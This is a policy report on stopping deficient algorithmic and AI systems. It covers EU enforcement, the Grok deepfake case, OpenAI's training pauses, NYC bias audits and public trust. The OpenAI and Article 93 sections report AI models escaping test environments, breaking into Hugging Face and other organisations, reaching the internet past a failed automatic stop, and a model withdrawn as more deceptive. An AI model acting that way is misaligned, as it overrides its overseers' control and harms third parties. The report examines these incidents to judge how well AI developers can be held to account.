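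In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, the national authority where a company has its main European base takes the lead in regulating it across Europe. OpenAI had no European base when ChatGPT launched, but in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised its Dublin subsidiary as one. The court held that the case should have moved to Ireland then. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law, so that question was still unresolved three years after the halt.

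The Irish authority has stopped some training without imposing a fine. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical safeguards. In August 2024 the authority asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. The GDPR covers personal data used to train a model that is still in development, even if the model never goes on sale, but it is much less useful when the danger comes from what the model can do.

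### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X used Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 and let it return within weeks, after X promised safeguards. The UK media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation the same month. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). The European Commission also opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That investigation began in January too, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting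 AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images, even when users said the people shown had not consented. By October, the company behind Grok, SpaceXAI, had agreed to further restrictions after talks with Ofcom. UK users can no longer create, view or share pornographic content with Grok's image tools, according to Tabahriti, in *L'autorité britannique de régulation des médias affirme que des inquiétudes persistent*. The restrictions apply only to users in the UK, so they cannot stop someone abroad from using Grok to undress a British woman in a photograph.

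Ofcom had gathered extensive evidence by October but had not decided whether X had broken the law. Before finding a breach, it must send X a provisional view and consider the reply. The Commission's case was also still open in early December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The delay supports enforcing existing rules, but the AI Act's new ban on tools of this kind, in force since 2 December, may be easier to enforce. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission has to judge how well a platform managed its risks, whereas a breach of the ban depends mainly on what the tool produces and what its maker did to prevent such output.

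### Withdrawing a model under Article 93

The AI Act lets the European Commission act against the model itself as well as the products that use it. *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. Restriction, withdrawal and recall don't have this condition and need only be "necessary and appropriate". The article sets no deadline for compliance, unlike Article 79, which applies to AI systems.

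The article calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring one. It can also accept binding commitments instead, as it can with AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office gather evidence by testing a model itself or appointing independent experts, with access to source code if necessary.

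The Commission has not yet used Article 93. Its first serious opportunity came from two disclosures in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission sent each company two requests for information, asking among other things how many incidents had occurred and how many had affected the EU. Both companies had replied by late November, but a spokesman refused to publish the numbers, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

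Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg added that proceedings could increase tensions with the US, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

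Whether the AI Act covers these incidents is disputed. The Irish lawyer Barry Scannell argues that it clearly excludes development and testing. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face, which has European customers. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

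Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawal and recall are poor remedies for a model that nobody outside the company has received. An order to reduce the risk, for example by improving the test environment, would be more useful.

### OpenAI's two pauses

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, and resumed them as it secured them. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a second reason for slowing down, which was early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach what its safety framework called a critical level of hacking ability.

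OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, while its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to work offline gained limited internet access during training and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But the automatic stop failed, and staff shut down the run two and a half hours after the alert (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*).

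In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause a model within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert unless they could show the alert was false. If this alert was highest-priority, which seems likely for an escape to the internet, OpenAI missed its target by two hours.

OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools. Before restarting, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to find weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. These conditions were clearer than those in many of the public cases, but OpenAI did not say how much red-teaming it would do or what result would count as a pass.

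Before the restart, OpenAI tightened its network controls and published draft guidelines for safer training. The guidelines recommend safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, so a complete one was still a goal two days before training resumed. Training restarted on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with the models cut off from the live internet.

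OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the system that followed. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before release. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment, to find weaknesses before another model does.

OpenAI's new central service, Control Room, can cut off a research job's access to a model. Before the model produces more output, the service checks that the job still has permission to run. If Control Room fails, every job loses access. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model stops within 35 seconds of an order. In September, though, two and a half hours passed between the alert and the shutdown. Control Room will shorten that delay only if staff or a monitoring program triggers it soon after an alert. According to CIOL's *OpenAI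 Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI has published neither independent test results for the service nor figures on how often it has stopped a job.

### Who could check OpenAI's account?

Hugging Face could confirm the July breach because it was the victim. In September, perhaps only the company whose chatbot the model contacted had any independent evidence, and it may have seen only a few ordinary questions. Outsiders also couldn't directly confirm that training had stopped without OpenAI's computing records.

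The grounds for restarting after a pause were the hardest to check. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company that loses time and money during a pause therefore decides when to end it.

That doesn't mean OpenAI restarted too early. During the same weeks, it cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own tests showed the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, so it is better evidence of caution than a policy document.

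In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators can talk to staff and see source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They could uncover a great deal, but OpenAI announced the agreements after the restart, and their access depends on contracts with the company they are assessing.

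California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 involving a loss of control. The claim is untested, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not publish. The European Commission is building its own test environments so that it need not rely on developers' results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would help it examine a model, but it would still need the company's records to check a past pause.

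Anthropic responded differently to its own incidents, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had, six months earlier, softened a promise to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that such promises are common in developers' safety policies, but a company can rewrite its own policy. Without access to both companies' evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI was unusually careful or Anthropic should have paused too.

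### Should a government be able to block a model?

The US Congress is considering how far the government should be able to overrule a developer. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not require outside evaluators to be licensed, and would override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

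There are good reasons to involve a court. A block on a widely used model could disrupt thousands of businesses, and a government might use the power to punish a company it dislikes or to help a competitor. A judge would make officials produce evidence first.

The bill's weakness is how much officials would have to prove. OpenAI's September incident would almost certainly not have met the bill's standard, because a model that asks a chatbot a few questions does not threaten an imminent catastrophe. Yet the incident exposed a gap that a more dangerous model could have used. Officials would also need evidence that is mostly held by the developer, and by the time they could show that a catastrophe was imminent, it might be too late to prevent it.

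Under Article 93, the European Commission can act before the company challenges the measure in court. This is faster than requiring a court's approval first, but a company may lose months of sales over a mistaken decision. As a compromise, officials could order a short halt when a developer's containment has failed, but would have to convince a judge to extend it. OpenAI's own 11-day pause suggests that a large developer can survive a short halt. For a downloadable model, the order would have to come before release.

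## When does stopping a system hold anyone to account?

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, an operator must explain itself to a forum that can judge it, and may face consequences, which can include having to stop the system. If the operator stops the system before anyone has judged it, the questions may end there, as they did when Sweden's benefits agency withdrew its risk model. An operator that keeps its system can still be accountable.

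### Five questions to ask about a halt

Five questions help to establish whether a halt was part of holding an operator to account:

- Did anyone publish the findings? Outsiders cannot judge a fault they can't read about, and *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors' reports do not always have to be public.
- Did the operator give reasons for its decision? An auditor can explain what was wrong with the software, but only the operator can explain why it stopped when it did and not earlier.
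- Can outsiders confirm that the system is off? An announcement is weaker evidence than letters or court papers in which the system's output would appear.
- Did anyone review past decisions?
- Who decides on a restart? An operator that decides alone can bring the system back once the forum has lost interest.

| Halted system | Findings published? | Reasons given? | Can outsiders confirm it is off? | Past decisions reviewed? | Who decides on a restart? |
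|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's A-level algorithm | Results public, but no formal finding first | Yes | Yes, from pupils' grades | Yes, all of them | Ministers and Ofqual |
| Robodebt | Yes, mostly in 2023 | Partly, in court in 2019 | Yes, people would receive debt notices | Yes, through refunds and two settlements | Parliament, by changing the law |
| Arkansas home-care formula, 2018 | Yes, in a court ruling | Yes, by the judge | Yes, from recipients' care | Only in a few cases | The court, once the state had adopted proper rules |
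| OxRec | Yes, in detail | Yes, to parliament | Largely, from reports to judges | No | The probation service |
| Swedish risk model | Partly, with no ruling on legality | No | No | No review announced | The agency |
| Australian payment cancellations | Yes, by the Ombudsman | Yes, through the Ombudsman | Yes, jobseekers would notice | Legal review under way in August 2025 | The department |
| ICE's Hurricane Score | No | No | No | Unknown | ICE |
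| OpenAI's September pause | Only the company's account | Yes | No | Does not apply | OpenAI |

The answers to these questions can change over time. When the Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged income in November 2019, the answers to the first and fourth questions would have been poor for Robodebt. The royal commission did not publish its report until more than three years later.

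OxRec does fairly well on the third because, according to the Algorithm Register, suspects receive the report with the tool's results, as do prosecutors and judges. A defence lawyer would therefore probably notice if probation officers started using it again. No one outside ICE can check on the Hurricane Score in a comparable way, because the people it rated never saw their scores.

Adding up the answers to score each case would be a mistake, because a disabled person in Arkansas who lost care in 2016 gained little from a public judgment if nobody reopened her case.

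### Audits without consequences in New York

People who want tougher consequences argue that an audit changes little if the operator can ignore the result. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is a test of that claim. Employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools must have an independent auditor check them for racial and sex bias before first use and every year after that, post a summary of the audit online, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

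The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If software advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7. US regulators have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the city has issued guidance that employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

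For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a determined applicant might. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both.

The other 373 employers posted no audit, but they may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool meets this test. An employer that posted no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.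 When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so other kinds of employer might have behaved differently.

Some employers seem to have hidden results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

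For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios among 386, but the 53% counts audits, each of which contains many ratios and is included if even one is below 0.8.

The true figures may be worse, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances half of white applicants and 40 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, for a ratio of 0.8. If it also rejected 50 people of unknown race, and all of them were Black, the real selection rate for Black applicants would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio about 0.53. In this worst case, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed the unknown applicants were spread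 across groups like the known ones.

The law led at least one employer to stop using automated tools for jobs in New York. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen to do this but still used such tools elsewhere. The researchers see such decisions as a sign that the law makes employers think about whether they need these tools. That is a benefit, but this employer stopped without having to publish anything, and applicants in other cities still face its tools. No one knows whether the recruiters who replaced the software in New York are fairer.

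### The comptroller's audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, testified that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called its system ineffective.

The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, especially since most applicants would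 not know they had anything to complain about.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had already published audits, so they were the employers most visibly trying to comply. The comparison did not cover employers that had published no audits.

DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had flagged. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though it was unlikely to find much without looking. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

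Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In September DCWP reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale's survey of the agency's recent work mentions no penalty under Local Law 144.

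New York's experience supports the case for consequences, but it does not show which ones are needed. Employers faced no penalty under the law for a biased result and, in practice, almost no risk of a penalty if they published nothing. A city could enforce the publication requirement more strictly without banning any tools.

### Could harsher penalties lead operators to hide more?

Local Law 144 also supports the opposite argument, that severe consequences discourage operators from disclosing faults or even looking for them. An employer that posts a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients that breaking the city's law is safer than complying.

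Suppose posting a bad audit adds a 10% chance (an invented figure) of losing a $5 million discrimination case. The expected cost of posting it is then $500,000. Hiding it for a year costs at most $547,500 in fines, at $1,500 a day. If the city catches one such employer in 50, the expected fine is about $11,000, so hiding the audit is far cheaper. Even if the city caught every employer, the two costs would be nearly equal. Heavier liability for bias would give employers more reason to hide audits, unless the fine for hiding them rose too.

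Since these studies, the legal risk of a discriminatory result has fallen at the federal level and risen in New York State. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on discriminatory effects alone. In December 2025, New York amended its law to say that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever the employer intended.

The best-known alternative is aviation's: NASA has run the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send it confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

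Legal protection can lead people to report more errors. After a 2001 Danish law gave aviation staff confidentiality and immunity for most errors, air traffic controllers filed nearly 1,000 reports in a year, up from about 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the increase cannot be credited to immunity alone. Nor does it prove that flying became safer, although authorities need to know about a hazard before they can fix it.

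This evidence applies best to individual employees. A programmer who notices that two formulas have been swapped is much like a pilot who has misread an altitude, and an agency loses little by promising not to punish either. The evidence applies less well to companies, because a pilot shares the danger with the passengers, while an employer may save money with a tool that harms only the people it rejects. Aviation reports are also confidential, and if bias audits were too, rejected applicants would never see the evidence they need.

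A law could combine the two approaches. It could heavily fine employers that hide or skip an audit, and reduce or waive the fine for those that publish a bad result and promptly act on it. Applicants would keep the right to sue. Some employers would still prefer to stay silent because they fear lawsuits most, but taking away that right would harm victims in order to encourage employers to be honest. Connecticut's new AI law offers a milder incentive. It does not require bias audits, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

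The auditors also need scrutiny, because in New York the employer chooses and pays them. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores, so those audits could not show how the tool treats people. Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution in which companies and their auditors reported false figures. In one such study, in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

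### When the software takes the blame for the policy

Stopping the software can protect the policy behind it from scrutiny. A minister can announce that a faulty algorithm is gone, and the public may stop asking about the rule it applied. The harm continues if staff keep applying the same policy by hand.

One way to check whether the fault lies in the software or the rule is to imagine a careful clerk applying the same rules without a computer. The clerk would not have swapped OxRec's two formulas, so correcting the software dealt with that fault. But a clerk following the Dutch childcare rules would still have demanded a whole year's benefit back from a parent who missed a small payment, and a clerk who averaged incomes with a calculator would have produced the same false debts as Robodebt. In such cases the software mainly determines how many people the policy harms and how quickly. The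 operator's managers may then be the wrong people to question, because Parliament or a minister has to answer for the rule.

Stopping the software is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of people harmed while politicians argue, and the policy may prove too expensive to continue if staff must apply it by hand. But the operator's reasons for stopping, the second of the five questions, should cover the policy as well as the code.

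New York State's LOADinG Act limits automation without making agencies explain it. Legislators introduced the act as a framework for overseeing automated decisions in state government. According to Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, they repealed its accountability requirements before these took effect, but kept and extended the rules that stop agencies from giving employees' duties to software. The institute opposes those rules because it thinks they make government less efficient. The rules protect the job of the official who decides a benefit claim, but they don't give the claimant a right to an explanation.

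### What registers can show about retired systems

Many governments publish registers or inventories of their algorithms. People can learn from a good entry that a system exists, who runs it, what it is for and its legal basis. A lawyer or journalist can use this information to request documents, and a dated entry can show when an agency changed its description.

Registers are less reliable as a record of systems that agencies have stopped using. After the pause, OxRec's entry in the Algorithm Register listed it as "in development" and gave no starting date, but the text still described the tool as in use by all the Dutch probation organisations. The entry did not mention the pause or the inspectors' findings. A reader who knew nothing else could easily conclude that OxRec was a new tool with no history of serious problems.

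City & State (2026) reports that New York City relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use, so agencies can leave systems out, as US federal agencies have. A city spokesman said the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools, but that could mean agencies were using more tools, reporting them more fully, or both. Agencies can also delete earlier disclosures, as US Homeland Security did when it relabelled some of its tools.

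Old versions disappear in the private sector too. New York has no central collection of Local Law 144 audits, and Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. They saved permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had saved it. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep all of them on a public website.

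A register of government systems could work the same way. When an agency retires a system, its entry would stay online and list the date of the halt, the reasons, a link to the findings, the result of any review of past decisions, and the name of whoever can approve a restart. The agency could still falsely report that the software is off, so an auditor would need to check a sample of entries against server logs, vendors' invoices and recent case files.

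## Does stopping a deficient system restore public trust?

Agencies may hope that halting a deficient system will win back trust. Surveys suggest that people want someone to have the power to stop harmful AI, and experiments suggest that news of one failure makes people more suspicious of other systems. There is much less evidence on how people react after an agency switches a system off. A public register of halted systems would make operators easier to judge, but it would also tell many people about faults they had never heard of.

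### What people want from regulators

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey on particular uses of AI, including benefit decisions. The institute ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute, another British research organisation, in October and November 2024. They surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part.

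In the survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Respondents did not have to weigh this against any drawback, such as a longer wait for a benefit decision, and many findings of deficiency would not justify the phrase "serious harm". People may also want a regulator to have this power without trusting an agency more after the regulator has used it.

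When asked what would make people more comfortable with AI, 72% of respondents chose laws and regulation, up from 62% two years earlier. The next most common choices were a way to appeal against AI decisions (65%) and information about how a system had reached a decision (61%). Stopping a system provides neither an appeal nor an explanation unless the operator adds them.

Only 18% of respondents had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for benefits, whereas 90% had heard of police facial recognition. If a benefits agency announces that it has stopped a faulty model, most people will therefore learn of the model and its failure at the same time. Concern about this use of AI was already growing, from 44% to 59% of respondents in two years. People on low incomes, who are more likely to need benefits, were less positive about AI in general.

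Later British polls are consistent with this. *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025) reports that 89% of respondents to a nationally representative poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute supported an independent AI regulator. In June 2026, 29% of respondents felt positive about AI and 63% felt positive about the National Health Service, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. A hospital that uses AI may therefore have more public trust to lose than the technology does.

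Research from other countries suggests that people care about who makes the final decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2020 German experiment in which people considered fully automated government decisions illegitimate but were more accepting of AI that supported an official. In a 2024 survey in Portugal, transparency and strong regulation mattered most for trust in government AI.

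### How one failure affects trust in other systems

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether people blame other algorithms for one algorithm's failure. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose an analysis to fit the results.

In one experiment based on the Arkansas home-care case, participants read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

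The table gives the average ratings from four of the experiments. The last column shows the effect size, d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Story and participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care in Arkansas; 205 people | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
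| Social security in the UK; 300 people, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud accusations in Michigan; 202 people with a technology background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan; 502 people | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

An effect of 0.36 means that roughly 64% of the people who read about the algorithm gave a higher rating than the average person who read about a human error. The difference is consistent but modest. People who worked or had trained in technology reacted in much the same way as everyone else.

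Longoni and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as more alike than human beings are. In the experiment on unemployment benefits, participants who thought that algorithms had a lot in common were more likely to expect another one to fail. To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants that different states used different contractors, so their algorithms had little in common. The average rating for another algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for another person.

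Human oversight had a similar effect. When participants read that the second algorithm would only assist an official, who would make the final decision, their rating fell from 5.39 to 4.30. This was slightly below the 4.60 for a person working alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

After a failure, some people may give up money they are entitled to. The researchers asked a representative US sample whether they would apply for disability benefits if they needed them. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", the average was 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's (d = 0.27). Among parents and expectant parents asked about a family benefit, the effect was twice as large (d = 0.55).

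The largest effect was on trust. People read about a failure in a police programme to prevent child abuse, then said how much they would trust another police department that used an algorithm or a person for this work. They trusted the department with the algorithm far less (d = 1.13). But they might have distrusted it without reading about the failure, because letting an algorithm watch for child abuse sounds alarming even if it works.

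That problem affects the other experiments too. In the main studies, every participant read about a failure, so the researchers could not measure how much the news changed anyone's opinion. The experiment on contractors partly addresses this problem, since a general dislike of algorithms should not disappear when people learn that algorithms differ. Participants were also responding to a short text, often paid 35 cents to do so, and were not deciding whether to claim money they needed. The researchers recorded their answers immediately and did not test whether the effect lasted.

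It can also be reasonable to generalise from one failure to another system. Longoni and colleagues say that government algorithms are unlikely to resemble each other, because agencies build their own or hire various contractors. But Oregon took the idea for its child-welfare tool from Allegheny County, and dozens of police departments bought PredPol's software. A fault in one department's copy is strong evidence that the others have it too. An agency that tells the public its system is different should therefore be able to say how.

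### Newer experiments

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the comparison missing from the earlier studies. Participants read about a chatbot or human assistant at work that either deliberately installed malicious software or simply did its job. In the first experiment, with about 720 people in the US, bad behaviour by one assistant worsened opinions of similar assistants about equally for chatbots and humans.

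In the second experiment, with 684 people, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. The bad AI still damaged the reputation of all AIs, but the bad human did not damage humanity's. This supports the idea that people treat AI as one group. The experiments concerned sabotage, though, so the finding may not apply to unintended faults, such as a coding error in a benefits formula.

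*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a similar "one bad apple" effect in research where people used several algorithms themselves. One algorithm's poor performance made them less willing to use unrelated ones. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), five confident but wrong answers from an AI were enough to reduce users' trust for a long time. Confident mistakes on one type of question, such as maths, also made users more wary of the AI's answers on another, such as trivia.

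The public's reaction may not match the seriousness of the fault. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes research showing that people infer too much from an AI's failure at a task that is easy for humans. It is easy to see that Robodebt was wrong to treat a student's earnings as steady all year. OxRec's swapped formulas were much harder to notice, but they affected the estimates in tens of thousands of assessments a year. Public anger is therefore a poor guide to which system an agency should stop first.

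People sometimes judge algorithms less harshly than they judge humans. Longoni and colleagues cite studies in which people felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and punished a brand less when an algorithm had caused the harm. An agency that blames its software may therefore escape some criticism while making people more suspicious of other agencies' software.

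### Trust in Australia after Robodebt

Centrelink, the benefits office that ran Robodebt, was the least trusted of 17 public services in a 2023 government report based on 12,000 responses. It scored 63% for trust, while the electoral commission scored 91% (Government News, *Survey reveals most and least trusted public services*). Centrelink had also come last in an earlier report, with the same 63% (HR Career, *Trust rises post-COVID*).

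These figures do not show how much damage Robodebt did, because they date from after the scheme ended. Centrelink might also have come last without Robodebt, because a benefits office has to refuse people money and chase repayments. It would be more useful to compare Centrelink's ratings from before 2015 with later ones, using the same question throughout.

The royal commission's report in July 2023 had no obvious effect on trust in public services as a whole. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services* (2024) found overall trust unchanged from the previous year, with Centrelink still among the two least trusted services. The 2025 edition found that overall trust had risen by four percentage points in a year, to 62%, and that Centrelink was one of five agencies where trust, satisfaction or both had risen by more than five points.

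That improvement came more than five years after the government had stopped averaging incomes, so it is hard to attribute to the halt. The inquiry's findings and better service may both have helped. Other events also affected trust in government. The pollster Roy Morgan linked record distrust in 2021 to sexual assault allegations surrounding the government and to long lockdowns. *Political crisis and social trust* (2024) notes that trust in Australia's political institutions had been falling since 2007, eight years before Robodebt began.

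National averages can also hide damage to a small group. An essay from the Australian Academy of the Humanities argues that Robodebt reduced trust in government and automation, particularly among people who depend on welfare. That is plausible, since about 433,000 people faced unlawful debts. But if all of them lost trust in Centrelink and nobody else did, a survey of all adults would show a fall of only about two percentage points.

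### Trust in the Netherlands after the childcare scandal

The Dutch data are better because the tax authority and its benefits office have asked the same question for years. They ask people to grade how well the organisation works, from 1 to 10. The table combines figures from Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs* (2024) and the Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025).

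| Who gave the grade | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit recipients, for the benefits office | 6.64 | 6.50 | 6.03 | 6.27 | 6.05 |
| Organisations that help recipients, for the benefits office | 6.80 | 6.41 | 6.51 | 6.46 | 6.55 |
| Private taxpayers, for the tax office | 6.60 | 6.45 | 6.08 | 6.12 | 5.92 |
| Tax advisers, for the tax office | 6.51 | 6.58 | 6.62 | 6.45 | 6.43 |

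Between 2019 and 2021, the share of benefit recipients who gave the benefits office a failing grade of 5 or lower rose from 17% to 31%. Despite the promise of compensation and the cabinet's resignation, 29% still gave it a failing grade in 2023.

There are possible explanations besides the scandal. The same recipients' grade had been as low as 6.10 in 2015 for other reasons. In 2023 the office changed the company that supplied its panel, which brought in more people with higher education. The worst year, 2021, was also a bad year for trust in the Dutch government generally.

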